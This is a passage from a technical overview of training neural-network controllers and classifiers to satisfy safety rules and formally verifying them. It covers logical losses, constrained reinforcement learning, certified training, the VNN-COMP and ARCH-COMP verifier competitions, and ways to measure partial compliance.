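The optimiser approximates that maximum by projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point, takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves any point that leaves the region back to its edge. If the optimiser could find the maximum exactly, a rule loss of zero would prove that the network satisfies the rule throughout the region, but an approximation can miss violations.

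Flinkow and colleagues trained rules into a controller for a small gliding drone. The network has six inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and one output, the position of the drone's centre of mass, which ranges from 0.181 to 0.193. One rule requires an output between 0.184 and 0.190 whenever the drone is close to its intended path and at a suitable pitch. Without the rule in training, 23 per cent of random test inputs satisfied it, and none did after a gradient search for violations. With the DL2 loss, 100 per cent of random inputs satisfied the rule, and 95 per cent did after the gradient search. The typical error in following the training data rose from 3 to 9 per cent of the output range.

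Another rule tells the drone to pitch down when it is far above the path. A controller that was not trained on this rule followed it at 97 per cent of random inputs, but in only 34 per cent of cases under the search. Random testing would have made that controller look nearly compliant. The search is a much better test, although Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that training on such losses gives almost no formal guarantee.

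### Between the samples

Suppose that training evaluates the three-neuron network at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The margin is 1 at all five points, so the penalty max(0, −f(x)) is zero at each of them and training does not remove the dip at 2.5.

A gradient search may also miss the violating set. If it starts at x = 2.1, the margin is 0.6 and the penalty is zero there and at all nearby points, so the gradient is zero and the search doesn't move. It can make progress only if it starts inside the violating set. If we remove the max and use −f(x) as the loss, the loss at 2.1 is −0.6 and increases to the right, so the search moves towards 2.5. A search that starts at x = 1 still doesn't move, because the function is flat there.

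Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, make this a main objection to DL2 and propose a logic, QLL, whose losses keep falling below zero after the rule is met. A comparison becomes a plain difference. For the obstacle rule, write a = y₀ − y₁ and b = y₀ − y₂. The loss for "or" is then

−(1/p) log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)).

As p grows, this approaches the smaller of a and b, which is y₀ − max(y₁, y₂), the measure c(x) from the definition of a hard constraint. Both turns influence the loss at any finite p, but the smoothing also makes the loss lower than c(x) by up to (log 2)/p, or 0.14 at p = 5. If the outputs for both turns are 0.1 below the output for forward, the loss is −0.04, as if the policy obeyed the rule, even though the robot drives forward.

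*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) calls a loss sound if a low value guarantees that the model obeys the rule, and complete if every model that obeys the rule has a low value. At a single input, DL2's loss is both, while the smoothed loss is slightly unsound. But in experiments by Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, the smoothed loss produced more compliant networks. They trained image classifiers, attacked them with a gradient search, and then ran a verifier on a random sample of the test images. The rules had to hold for every image within a small distance ε of a test image. The table gives percentages averaged over five training runs.

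| Rule | Training loss | Accuracy | Survived attack | Proved | Undecided after 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing must outscore all footwear, and vice versa | Data only | 87.4 | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| | DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| | QLL | 85.2 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| The correct digit must score highest | Data only | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| | QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
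| Exactly one of each pair of opposite dice faces is visible | Data only | 83.8 | 25.6 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| | DL2 | 83.7 | 90.0 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| | QLL | 82.5 | 51.5 | 14.7 | 5.9 |

For the DL2 networks in the clothing test, the attack found a nearby violation for 0.2 per cent of images, while the verifier found one for about a third of the images it checked. In the dice test, DL2 raised the attack score from 26 to 90 per cent, but the share proved to satisfy the rule fell from 6 to 3 per cent. A likely explanation is that DL2's flat loss also weakens the attack, which searches by climbing the loss, so training with DL2 makes the attack easier to withstand.

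The cleanest evidence on this point comes from a simpler rule, which only requires the score of the correct digit to exceed a threshold. The rule contains no "and" or "or", so the logics differ only in whether the loss stops at zero. The verifier proved it for 24 per cent of images after DL2 training and 93 per cent after QLL training. Results for the other rules vary widely between runs (46.0 ± 23.2 for QLL on digits), and Flinkow and colleagues describe their experiments as purely demonstrative. They also acknowledge that they cannot yet prove how low the loss must be for the rule to hold.

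Even a "hard" constraint may apply only at sampled states. In *Knowledge Infused Policy Gradients for Adaptive Pandemic Control*, Roy, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to order lockdowns in a simulated epidemic and imposed expert rules in two ways. Their soft method nudges an action's score at each update. Their hard method solves a linear program in which the score must equal a prescribed value, but only at recorded states that match the rule. It then mixes the solution into the policy with a weight that decreases during training. After 20 simulated runs, the policies chose the right action in 80 per cent of test cases with the soft method, 85 per cent with the hard one and 40 per cent without rules. Both methods guide the policy, but neither constrains it in states that the simulator has not produced.

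### Constrained reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner has no fixed set of training inputs, because its own actions determine which states it meets. Researchers usually express safety here through a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost C(s, a) for taking action a in state s and a limit d. With J_r(π) and J_C(π) for the expected total reward and cost of a run under policy π, the task is to

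maximise J_r(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The Lagrangian method moves the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The learner looks for a policy that makes L as large as possible when λ is set to make L as small as possible. If a policy's cost exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound, so it can't be the solution. If its cost is below the limit, L is smallest when λ is zero, which leaves only the reward.

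In practice the two are adjusted in turn: the learner improves the policy for the current λ, measures its average cost over a batch of runs and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a small step size. Take d = 500 and η = 0.001. A batch with an average cost of 800 raises λ by 0.3, and one with an average cost of 400 lowers it by 0.1. The multiplier is a price for violations, like the weights μ₁ and μ₂ on the slack in advice, but here the designer sets the acceptable cost and training finds the price. That is a real improvement, since the right price depends on the data.

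Constrained reinforcement learning can express a region rule by assigning a cost of 1 to every forbidden action inside the region and setting the cost limit to zero. Meeting that limit would still ensure compliance only in the states the policy visits. Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) write in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* that numerical optimisation seldom achieves a cost of exactly zero, so designers choose a positive limit.

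### The colonoscopy study

Corsi and colleagues wanted a robotic endoscope to steer itself through the colon without pressing into the wall, since pressure can perforate it. They worked in a simulator with deformable tissue, where a capsule with a camera moves forward at 3 mm per second. A program divides the camera image into a four-by-four grid and gives the policy only the average brightness of each square, which makes 16 inputs between 0 and 1. The policy turns the capsule up, down, left or right, or keeps its heading.

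A wall close to the camera reflects a lot of light, so brightness indicates a nearby wall. Each of the four safety rules concerns one side of the image. When the squares on that side have values between 0.8 and 1 and the clear squares have values between 0 and 0.6, the policy must not turn towards the bright side. Each region is a 16-dimensional box, and the rule allows the other four actions.

The study compared PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with L-PPO, which adds the Lagrangian method. Both received a reward of 10 for reaching the end of the colon, a penalty of 0.01 for touching the wall, and otherwise a small penalty that grew with the remaining distance. L-PPO also had a cost of 1 for each time step in contact with the wall and a limit of 500 on the total cost. A single collision can add many units of cost because it can last many steps.

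Corsi and colleagues trained 5,000 policies from different random starting weights on the hardest of four colon models. They selected the best 300 by success rate and number of collisions, and ran a verifier on 300 policies for each method. The table shows how many policies broke each rule.

| Method | Up | Down | Left | Right | Policies that met all four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 300 | 246 | 80 | 167 | 0 |
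| L-PPO | 221 | 198 | 53 | 161 | 3 |

Every PPO policy broke the "up" rule. Corsi and colleagues suggest that the capsule rarely encountered images with a bright upper part during training, so the policies had little chance to learn how to respond to them. The fault did not show in the policies' performance, as PPO and L-PPO both reached the end of every colon model in every trial. L-PPO also took shorter paths than PPO in all but the simplest colon. In one PPO policy, changing a single brightness value by 0.18 turned a safe action into a forbidden one.

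The constraint reduced violations of all four rules, by about a quarter for "up" but by less than 4 per cent for "right". L-PPO's cost counted contact with the wall, not violations of the rules, but on the images they encounter, policies that avoid contact tend to turn away from bright areas. If obeying one rule did not affect the chance of obeying another, about ten of the 300 L-PPO policies would have met all four. Only three did, so some policies may have obeyed one rule by favouring a direction that broke another.

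The safe policies therefore came from selection as much as from training. The verifier rejected 297 of 300 candidates, all of which had performed very well in simulation. This approach is practical for a small network with 16 inputs, but less so as training and verification require more compute. With more rules, probably no candidate would pass. Some of the rejected policies may also be harmless in use, because the boxes include brightness patterns that no colon produces.

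### Training on a bound for the whole region

A verifier can help train policies, as well as filter finished ones, if the trainer uses its calculations as a loss. The simplest version uses interval bounds. It starts from the limits of the region and calculates, one operation at a time, the lowest and highest values each part of the network could take.

For the three-neuron network and 0 ≤ x ≤ 4, relu(x − 2) lies between 0 and 2, relu(x − 2.5) between 0 and 1.5, and relu(x − 3) between 0 and 1. The margin can't be lower than

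1 − 4 × 2 + 8 × 0 − 4 × 1 = −11.

The true minimum is −1. The bound is so pessimistic because it combines the highest value of the first neuron with the lowest value of the second, and no single x produces both. But the bound covers every point in the region, so it includes the dip that fell between the five sample points. The penalty of max(0, 11) also gives training a direction in which to change the weights. Moving the first neuron's weight from −4 towards zero raises the bound by 2 for every unit. If both weights of −4 are changed to −0.25, the bound becomes 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which proves the rule at every point of the region.

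This method, often called certified training, also penalizes networks that already comply. If the last two switches are moved to 2.1 and 2.2, the dip becomes so shallow that the margin never falls below 0.6. But the interval bound is then −14.2, so training would flatten this harmless dip too. Cutting the region into pieces helps, because the bound on each piece is tighter. But on the stretch from 3 to 4, where the original margin is exactly 1, the bound is −7, and it reaches zero only when the pieces are an eighth wide.

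Chung and Kousik avoid this pessimism by computing the exact set of outputs that a region produces. They represent sets as hybrid zonotopes. A zonotope is a polytope made by stretching, squashing and shifting a cube. A hybrid zonotope adds yes-or-no variables to represent non-convex shapes too, such as unions of polytopes. A ReLU network turns one hybrid zonotope into another, and the description grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

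The loss is based on r*, the scale to which the region must shrink towards its centre for its outputs to only just touch the unsafe set. In the three-neuron example, the centre is x = 2 and the nearest violation is at x = 2.25, an eighth of the way to the region's edge. This gives r* = 0.125 and a loss of 1 − r* = 0.875. Training pushes the violation outwards, and the full region is safe once r* exceeds 1.

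The exact r* comes from solving a mixed-integer program, but the result often stays the same when the weights change slightly, so it gives no direction for updating them. Chung and Kousik therefore train on a relaxed version, in which the binary variables can take any value between 0 and 1, and run the exact check after every five updates. Training stops when the check proves that the rule holds. They contrast this with training on a verifier's counterexamples one at a time, where fixing one point can break another and the process may never end.

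On a test problem with two inputs and two outputs, the method repaired a network of 10 neurons in 0.08 seconds and one of 240 neurons in 48 seconds. An earlier method from the same group took 27 minutes to repair a network of 20 neurons and did not finish on one of 30. For the largest network, computing the gradient took almost all of the time, at about 12 seconds per update, while the exact check took 0.3 seconds. After the initial fitting, these tests optimised only for safety, so they do not measure how much the repair reduced accuracy.

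The two control examples used smaller networks. In the first, a controller with three hidden neurons learned in 13 seconds to keep a simple moving system inside a non-convex safe set at every step, though Chung and Kousik report that this example was very sensitive to the training settings. In the second, a policy with 20 hidden neurons learned to park a drifting car between obstacles. The safety guarantee for the car is limited because it relies on a second network's predictions of the car's path, and they estimated the largest prediction error by sampling.

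### Bounds over many steps

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, apply the same idea to trajectories. They assume that a known ReLU network predicts the next state from the current state and action. Chaining this network with the controller K times gives one deep network from the starting state to the state after K steps. A verification tool encloses all the states that the system could have reached by then in a box, and the training loss is positive whenever the box overlaps the unsafe set. For an obstacle occupying the interval from a to b and a box from l to u, the loss is

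max(0, u − a) × max(0, b − l).

The boxes get looser with every step, so Wu and colleagues lengthen the horizon gradually. They start from a policy trained by ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, make it provably safe for one step, then for two, and so on. They also store the starting regions that came close to danger and keep training on them, because a change that makes step 20 safe can make step 5 unsafe. To save memory and time, they compute the bounds in stages, using the box from one stage as the input to the next. For 20 steps of lane following, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training from 186 seconds to 25.

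When one controller could not cover all starting states, others were trained for the rest. At the start of a run, the system looks up a controller proven safe from the run's starting state. In the three-dimensional drone task, a single controller was provably safe from only 75 per cent of the starting region.

Wu and colleagues compared their method with five others that use soft constraints, including PPO with the Lagrangian method. Each horizon in the table is the number of steps for which the verifier proved safety from every starting state.

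| Task | Horizon | Best horizon of the five others | Reward | Highest reward of the five others | Controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 | 1 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 | 2 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 | 4 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 | 2 |
| Drone in three dimensions, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 | More than one |

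Requiring provable safety reduced the reward by 44 per cent in lane following and by much less elsewhere. A run lasts 500 steps, and even the longest proof covers less than a fifth of it. For the three-dimensional drone, the proof covers 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds of flight. Ten million sampled starting states produced no violation over the full 500 steps, which is encouraging but, like any other test, does not prove safety. The proofs also apply only to the networks that approximate the physics, each with two layers of between 6 and 16 neurons.

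The comparison somewhat exaggerates how unsafe the other methods are. Only the new method trained its controllers to have tight bounds, and a controller with loose bounds can fail verification even if it never crashes. One of the other methods kept the two-dimensional drone safe among fixed obstacles from 99.5 per cent of sampled starting states, yet the verifier could not prove 50 steps of safety from any part of the starting region. However, soft constraints also left real violations. In the three-dimensional task, the safest of the five failed from about 12 per cent of sampled starting states.

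More recent work on logical losses doesn't establish how much of this advantage comes from the bounds. Flinkow and colleagues left certified training to future work in 2025, and the comparison with QLL a year later tested penalties only against each other and against a network trained on data alone. A fair test would be to train the same network on the same rule, once with an unclipped penalty and once with a region-wide bound, then run the same verifier on both results with equal computing time.

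## How can a rule be checked at every point of a region?

A verifier can search for a counterexample until it finds one or proves that none exists. It can also enclose all the outputs that a region can produce and compare the enclosure with the unsafe outputs. Marzari and colleagues call these the satisfiability and the reachability formulations. With X for the region and Y for the unsafe outputs, the first asks whether there is

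an x in X with f(x) in Y.

The second computes a set R(X) that contains f(x) for every x in X. If R(X) and Y share no points, the rule holds. If R(X) lies entirely in Y, the policy breaks the rule at every input in the region. If they partly overlap, the check is inconclusive, because R(X) is usually larger than the true set of outputs and the overlap may contain none of those outputs.

A verifier is sound if it reports a rule as proved only when the rule is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the rule or finds a counterexample. A program that computes one loose enclosure and then stops can be sound but is not complete.

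### A network small enough to check by hand

Take the network

y = relu(x) + relu(−x), for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1,

and the rule y ≤ 1. The network computes the absolute value of x, so the rule is true, with nothing to spare at x = −1 and x = 1.

To search for a counterexample, go through the on-off patterns of the two neurons. Each pattern makes y linear:

- If only the first neuron is on, y = x, and a counterexample needs x > 1.
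- If only the second is on, y = −x, and a counterexample needs x < −1.
- If both are on or both are off, x = 0 and y = 0.

None of these has a solution inside the region, which proves the rule.

With interval bounds, each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 1. As before, the bounds don't account for both neurons depending on the same x, and splitting the region helps. If we split it at 0, the second neuron is 0 for x between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron is 0, and y again lies between 0 and 1. The two halves cover the region, so the rule holds everywhere in it.

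Linear relaxation gets there without a cut. It bounds each neuron by straight lines in place of constants. If a neuron's input v ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, the line joining the two ends of its graph lies above the graph:

relu(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

Here that gives relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Add the two, and x cancels, leaving y ≤ 1.

Any line αv with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, because it never rises above the graph. With α₁ for the first neuron and α₂ for the second, the bound is y ≥ (α₁ − α₂)x. Choosing α₁ = α₂ gives the exact bound y ≥ 0, while α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives only y ≥ −1. Because every choice gives a valid bound, a verifier can adjust the α values by gradient ascent and keep the best bound it finds.

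### Branch and bound

Linear relaxation is not always enough. The previous section ended up with a harmless network that interval bounds could not clear:

f(x) = 1 − 4 relu(x − 2) + 8 relu(x − 2.1) − 4 relu(x − 2.2),

with the rule f(x) ≥ 0 for 0 ≤ x ≤ 4. The true minimum is 0.6 and the interval bound is −14.2. For the two neurons with negative weights, the upper lines are x/2 and 0.45x. The middle neuron needs a lower line, so

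f(x) ≥ 1 − 3.8x + 8α(x − 2.1).

The best α, 0.475, gives a bound of −6.98. This is about half as bad as the interval bound, but still useless as a proof.

We can cut the region at 2.1, where the middle neuron switches. To the left of the cut, the second and third neurons are off and the upper line for the first is x/21, so f(x) ≥ 1 − 4x/21, which is at least 0.6. To the right, the first two neurons are on, so only the third needs a line, and the bound is again 0.6. One cut is enough to prove the rule and find the exact minimum.

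Branch and bound automates this:

1. Compute a bound for the region. If it proves the rule, stop.
2. Try some points in the region. If one breaks the rule, report it and stop.
3. Otherwise split the problem in two and treat each part in the same way.

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if the verifier splits on whether a neuron is on or off. The process has to end, because once the verifier has fixed every neuron, f is linear and a linear program gives the exact answer. However, the number of parts can double with every split.

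The cut at 2.1 split both the input range and the middle neuron, but with more inputs, one cut usually can't do both. Halving each of the robot's nine inputs would produce 512 boxes, whereas fixing one neuron always produces two subproblems. The verifier PyRAT splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

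The winner of that competition, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs most of the computation on graphics processors. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, which it tunes for every layer at once. Each split fixes a neuron by adding an inequality, v ≥ 0 or v ≤ 0, which the verifier includes in the bound with a non-negative multiplier β. The list u served the same purpose for the inequalities of a polytope in the proof for linear advice. The tool also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation, and can switch to a mixed-integer program for small networks. In 2025 its developers added a step that discards parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample. They report that this cut running time by more than half on some control problems.

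### Why no method is fast on every network

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. A benchmark that Edoardo Manino contributed to the competition shows why. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them. No known algorithm does this quickly for every formula.

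The benchmark turns each formula into a network with one input per variable, ranging from 0 (false) to 1 (true). One construction of the same size as Manino's uses one neuron per clause and two per variable. For the clause above, the neuron

relu(c − a − b)

is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let the first output, y₁, be 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so that it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. Inputs such as a = b = c = 0.5 would get round this, so the second output, y₂, adds up

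relu(x) − relu(2x − 1)

over all the variables x. This is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A verifier that settled every such question quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and individual problems may be easy. Manino's benchmark contains 100 formulas, half of them solvable, with up to 100 variables. Three of the seven ranked verifiers settled all 100 formulas. PyRAT found solutions to all 50 solvable formulas but proved only nine of the others unsolvable.

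### The aircraft networks

The best-known test case for verifiers is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural networks have five inputs: the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network computes a score for each of five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 neurons in six layers.

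In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published ten rules for these networks, along with a verifier called Reluplex. One rule covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Its region is:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction within 0.06 radians of straight ahead
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (exactly opposite would be π)
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second
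- intruder's speed of at least 960 feet per second

In this region, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The rule has the same form as the robot's obstacle rule.

A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, too many to check one by one. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It treats the input and output of each neuron as separate variables, solves the linear constraints, and then repairs the pairs that do not match the ReLU function. It considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only when repeated repairs fail, so in practice it avoids checking most of the patterns. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

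The competition checks the first four rules on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. In 2025 it allowed 116 seconds for each. Three verifiers (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum) solved all of them, and on several problems nnenum took less than two seconds without a graphics processor. The manual for the 2026 release of MATLAB includes a check that once took days as a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

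The verifiers proved 139 of the 186 rules and found counterexamples to the other 47, so these networks break about a quarter of the rules the benchmark applies to them.

### The state of the art

The competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. There were 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones, which fewer teams had voted for. Each problem consists of a network, a rule and a time limit. A team gains 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for a wrong one, so guessing lowers its score on average.

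On the regular benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95 per cent. A single benchmark with small networks of about 4,000 parameters supplies 1,080 of those problems, and without it the share is 92 per cent. All 124 unsettled problems involve image classifiers. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks, the last two from the extended group.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
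|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Image generator with a discriminator (cGAN) | Up to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% |
| Small photographs, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | Up to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| Vision transformers | Up to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
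| Full-size photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

The verifier settled every problem on some networks, including the largest, and did worst on some of the smallest. Part of the reason is how the teams chose the problems. Some VGGNet-16 rules allow a change to only one pixel, while the transformer benchmark excludes every image that a basic method could verify or for which an attack could find a counterexample. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU is. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a verifier would succeed on a network of a given size.

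Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen entered a program called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network to have more neurons whose state is uncertain without changing its outputs. On their benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled 78 per cent of the problems and the runner-up 35 per cent.

### Wrong verdicts

A team that reports a counterexample must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it. In 2025 the organisers found that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another because of rounding, so they scored the competition twice, once by the exact result and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The table gives the number of wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples on the regular benchmarks.

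| Verifier | Exact result | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox made most of the errors, and its developer openly explains why. The program samples the region and refines the most extreme outputs it finds, so it declares a rule proved when it has only failed to find a violation. On the sentence classifiers, it declared 795 rules proved when only 433 were true. NNV's mode for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which probably explains its results on CIFAR-100. It declared 190 of the 200 rules proved, but α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 of NNV's verdicts must be wrong. NNV still came first on that benchmark under exact scoring.

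Errors are more worrying in verifiers that do aim at proof, because their purpose is to rule out errors. The SoundnessBench benchmark consists of 50 false rules with counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual attacks. NeuralSAT reported 12 of these rules as proved, and CORA reported 18. The designers also built α,β-CROWN, which found all 50 counterexamples, so the benchmark may favor their own tool. The 30 proofs are still wrong, though, because every rule has a known counterexample.

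An engineer can reduce this risk by running two verifiers that work differently. A better remedy, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is for verifiers to supply a proof with every "proved" result that a separate, simpler program can check.

*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) schedules the next results for presentation in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026, so the 2025 figures may already understate what verifiers can do.

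### From one decision to a whole run

All of these problems concern a single pass through a network. To check a trajectory rule, such as "the car never comes too close", a verifier also needs a model of the physics. In closed-loop verification the verifier follows a set of states forward in time:

1. Enclose the outputs of the network over the current set of states.
2. Enclose the states that the physics can produce from there before the next decision.
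3. Check whether any of these states is unsafe.
4. Start again from the new set.

The enclosures get looser with every step, as the boxes do in Wu and colleagues' training method. A verifier can slow this by splitting the starting region into pieces, but it must then follow each piece separately.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 control problems of this kind. The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. In one problem, a car follows another that suddenly brakes. The starting region covers a range of positions and speeds. For five seconds, the gap has to stay above 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. All four tools proved that it does, in between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

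Longer or faster loops are much harder to verify. A controller that balances a pole on a cart makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 decisions in a ten-second run. Only CORA produced a proof, and only after shrinking the starting region to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, or 2.6 per cent of its volume. The rule for a docking spacecraft sets a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target, and no tool proved the full rule. Simulated runs obeyed the limit, but the enclosures grew too large for a proof. In one problem with a quadrotor drone, CORA took 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach, a relative of α,β-CROWN, took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting region a hundredth as wide in each of the six dimensions that vary. The tools settled essentially the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

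The training method also makes a large difference to how easily a controller can be verified. In one problem, a robot must drive around an obstacle using one of two controllers of the same size, one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second. This supports training on bounds, at least when someone intends to verify the controller.

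### When the region is at fault

A closed-loop counterexample may also show that the rule is impossible to satisfy. Another of the problems uses VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and issues new advice every second. At the start, the aircraft is between 129 and 133 feet above an intruder and descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The rule requires the vertical distance to exceed 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds.

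The networks only give advice, and the pilot chooses an acceleration from a short list that the advice permits. The rule is supposed to hold for every choice, but the tools simplified the problem by fixing the pilot's strategy. For a pilot who always takes the middle option, the tools proved the rule for the two slower descents, at 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, and refuted it for the two faster ones. For a pilot who always takes the option that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder, they proved it only at 19.5 feet per second, so the result at 22.5 depends on the pilot's strategy even with the same networks.

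The two faster descents are a different matter. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. Start 129 feet above the intruder at 25.5 feet per second and apply that acceleration at once. After two seconds the distance is

129 − 2 × 25.5 + ½ × 10.7 × 2² ≈ 99.5 feet.

At 28.5 feet per second, even an aircraft that starts 133 feet above the intruder comes within 100 feet of it. No advice could have prevented these violations, so retraining the networks would not help. The engineer would have to shrink the starting region or add a rule that applies earlier and keeps the aircraft out of this position.

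### What a proof covers

A proof holds for a particular model of the network and its surroundings, and a small change to the model can reverse the result. In the ARCH comparison, a controller has to bring a pendulum below a certain angle within half a second. Three tools modeled a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds, as the problem specifies, and proved that it meets this requirement. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and it found a starting point from which the pendulum arrives too late. Both results are correct for the systems they describe, so an engineer has to know whether her controller updates at fixed intervals or continuously.

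Sometimes the verified network is a substitute for the real one. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns neural networks that look up records in a database. The real design has several networks and a switch that picks one of them, which was awkward for verifiers, so the team trained a single larger network in its place. A proof about the replacement does not apply to the original. Likewise, a proof about the colonoscopy policy starts from 16 brightness values and assumes that the program computing them from the camera image works correctly.

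Rounding matters most when a rule holds with no margin. The absolute-value network satisfies y ≤ 1 exactly, but with different weights, a rounding error could push an output just above 1. Many verifiers model the network using real-number arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step, in a way that can vary with the hardware. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding. With other tools, an engineer can prove a slightly stricter rule, such as y ≤ 0.999, as long as the margin exceeds any rounding error the network can accumulate. The absolute-value network would fail this rule, so the engineer would have to retrain it or relax the original limit.

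A proof applies only to the region its rule specifies. The head-on rule for ACAS Xu covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, where two aircraft at the specified speeds would meet in less than a second. A proof of this rule does not cover the advice given at 5,000 feet, where a turn would do more good.

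## How is partial compliance with a rule measured?

A verifier returns the same verdict for a policy that breaks a rule at a handful of inputs as for one that breaks it throughout the region. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that these verdicts don't help in choosing between two networks that both fail, even if one fails only in a small patch around the counterexample and the other almost everywhere. To choose between them, an engineer has to know how serious the violations are, how often they will happen and where they lie.

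### Four measures

Let c(x) again be the amount by which the output misses the condition at x, so that the policy breaks the rule wherever c(x) > 0. The violating set V contains all such inputs in the region X. Four numbers can describe how far the policy complies:

- The largest shortfall is the maximum of c(x) over X, or zero if that maximum is negative.
- The violating share is vol(V)/vol(X), the fraction of the region's volume on which the policy breaks the rule.
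- The violation probability is the chance that an input lies in V, given that the policy meets it in use and that it lies in X.
- The expected cost is the average, over many runs, of C(s₀, a₀) + C(s₁, a₁) + …, the total cost of a run.

The slack bound for linear advice limits the largest shortfall, and the Lagrangian method limits the expected cost. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "violation rate" for the share of inputs on which the network violates the rule.

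The three-neuron network that dips below zero between x = 2.25 and x = 2.75 has a largest shortfall of 1 and a violating share of one eighth. Its violation probability also depends on which readings occur in use, so it can't be calculated from the weights alone. The probability is zero if every reading is below 2, and one if the robot parks where the reading is 2.5.

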